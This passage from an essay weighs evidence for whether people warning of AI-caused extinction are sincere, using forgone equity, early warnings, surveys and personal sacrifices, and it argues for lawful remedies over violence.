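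Telling doomers to stop stating their belief altogether is much harder to defend. Their silence would make a lawful solution less likely if the belief is true, and would make the belief harder to correct if it's false. People who already feared extinction would also no longer hear from those most likely to talk them out of violence.

Anyone who dares believers to prove their sincerity should take the same care. In his column, Saletan in effect told abortion opponents what he thought they would do if they really believed abortion was murder. Media Matters' *Slate's Saletan plays with fire* then asked how they might react if he failed to persuade them that it wasn't.

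### Fair evidence of sincerity

Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity because people who believe their own warnings are much more likely to do it than people who are pretending, whatever they think about violence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. If believers are five times as likely to do this as people who don't believe their warnings, an estimate of 50% that he was sincere should rise to 83%. He still has some financial interest in AI because he holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. But his post accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so he probably wasn't trying to promote either one.

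People are also more likely to be sincere if they gave the same warning before they could profit from it. Goedecke notes that Yudkowsky was publishing papers about extinction from AI by 2008. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, says the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they founded those companies, and often before they had jobs in AI. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The survey is good evidence against the theory that companies invented the worry to sell products, though it can't show whether any particular executive is sincere.

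The abortion debate has similar evidence. BMJ's *Are prolifers hypocritical?* (2020) cites a finding that American Christians, who generally oppose abortion, are twice as likely to adopt as the general population. This fits their stated beliefs, but they may have many other reasons to adopt.

Working at an AI company is weak evidence for or against someone's sincerity about AI risk. Hubinger thinks AI could kill everyone and works for a company that builds it, which many people find baffling. As Goedecke explains, a sincere person could take such a job in the hope of reaching superintelligence before someone less careful does. Someone who just wanted the salary could take it too.

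One of the posters Zvi quoted joked that doomers reject violence in favor of paying AI companies $200 a month. This is a stronger criticism than asking why they don't bomb anything, because a doomer can cancel a subscription without hurting anyone. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that the current kind of AI agent can become superintelligent on its own, but he took the Anthropic researchers at their word and was furious. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he supported a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggested that Congress might act next. So even an angry reader who thinks the developers mean what they say can try lawful remedies first.

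Many people find doomers too calm to be believed. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, discusses a long, careful post by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Shlegeris gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year, problems with misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg accepts that safety researchers are sincere, but says that he and most other people would be frantic if they believed this. He finds StopAI's protesters easier to relate to, because some lived in homeless shelters to campaign and got arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates.

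These sacrifices are good evidence of belief, and a calm manner does little to weaken that evidence. People with terminal illnesses still do their laundry, and people who work with danger learn to discuss it calmly. Wennerberg also suspects that doomers take some pleasure in imagining the apocalypse. If he's right, they may believe it is likely partly because the idea excites them, which is a reason to check their judgment but doesn't make them insincere.

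Financial decisions may be better evidence of sincerity than tone of voice, if we interpret them carefully. A doomer with a P(doom) of 50% still has a good chance of needing a pension, so saving for one isn't hypocritical. Someone who was nearly certain of doom would have much less reason to save. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning in the late 1950s, was evidently sincere about the danger. He later wrote that he had turned down his employer's generous retirement plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect, though he lived to 92.
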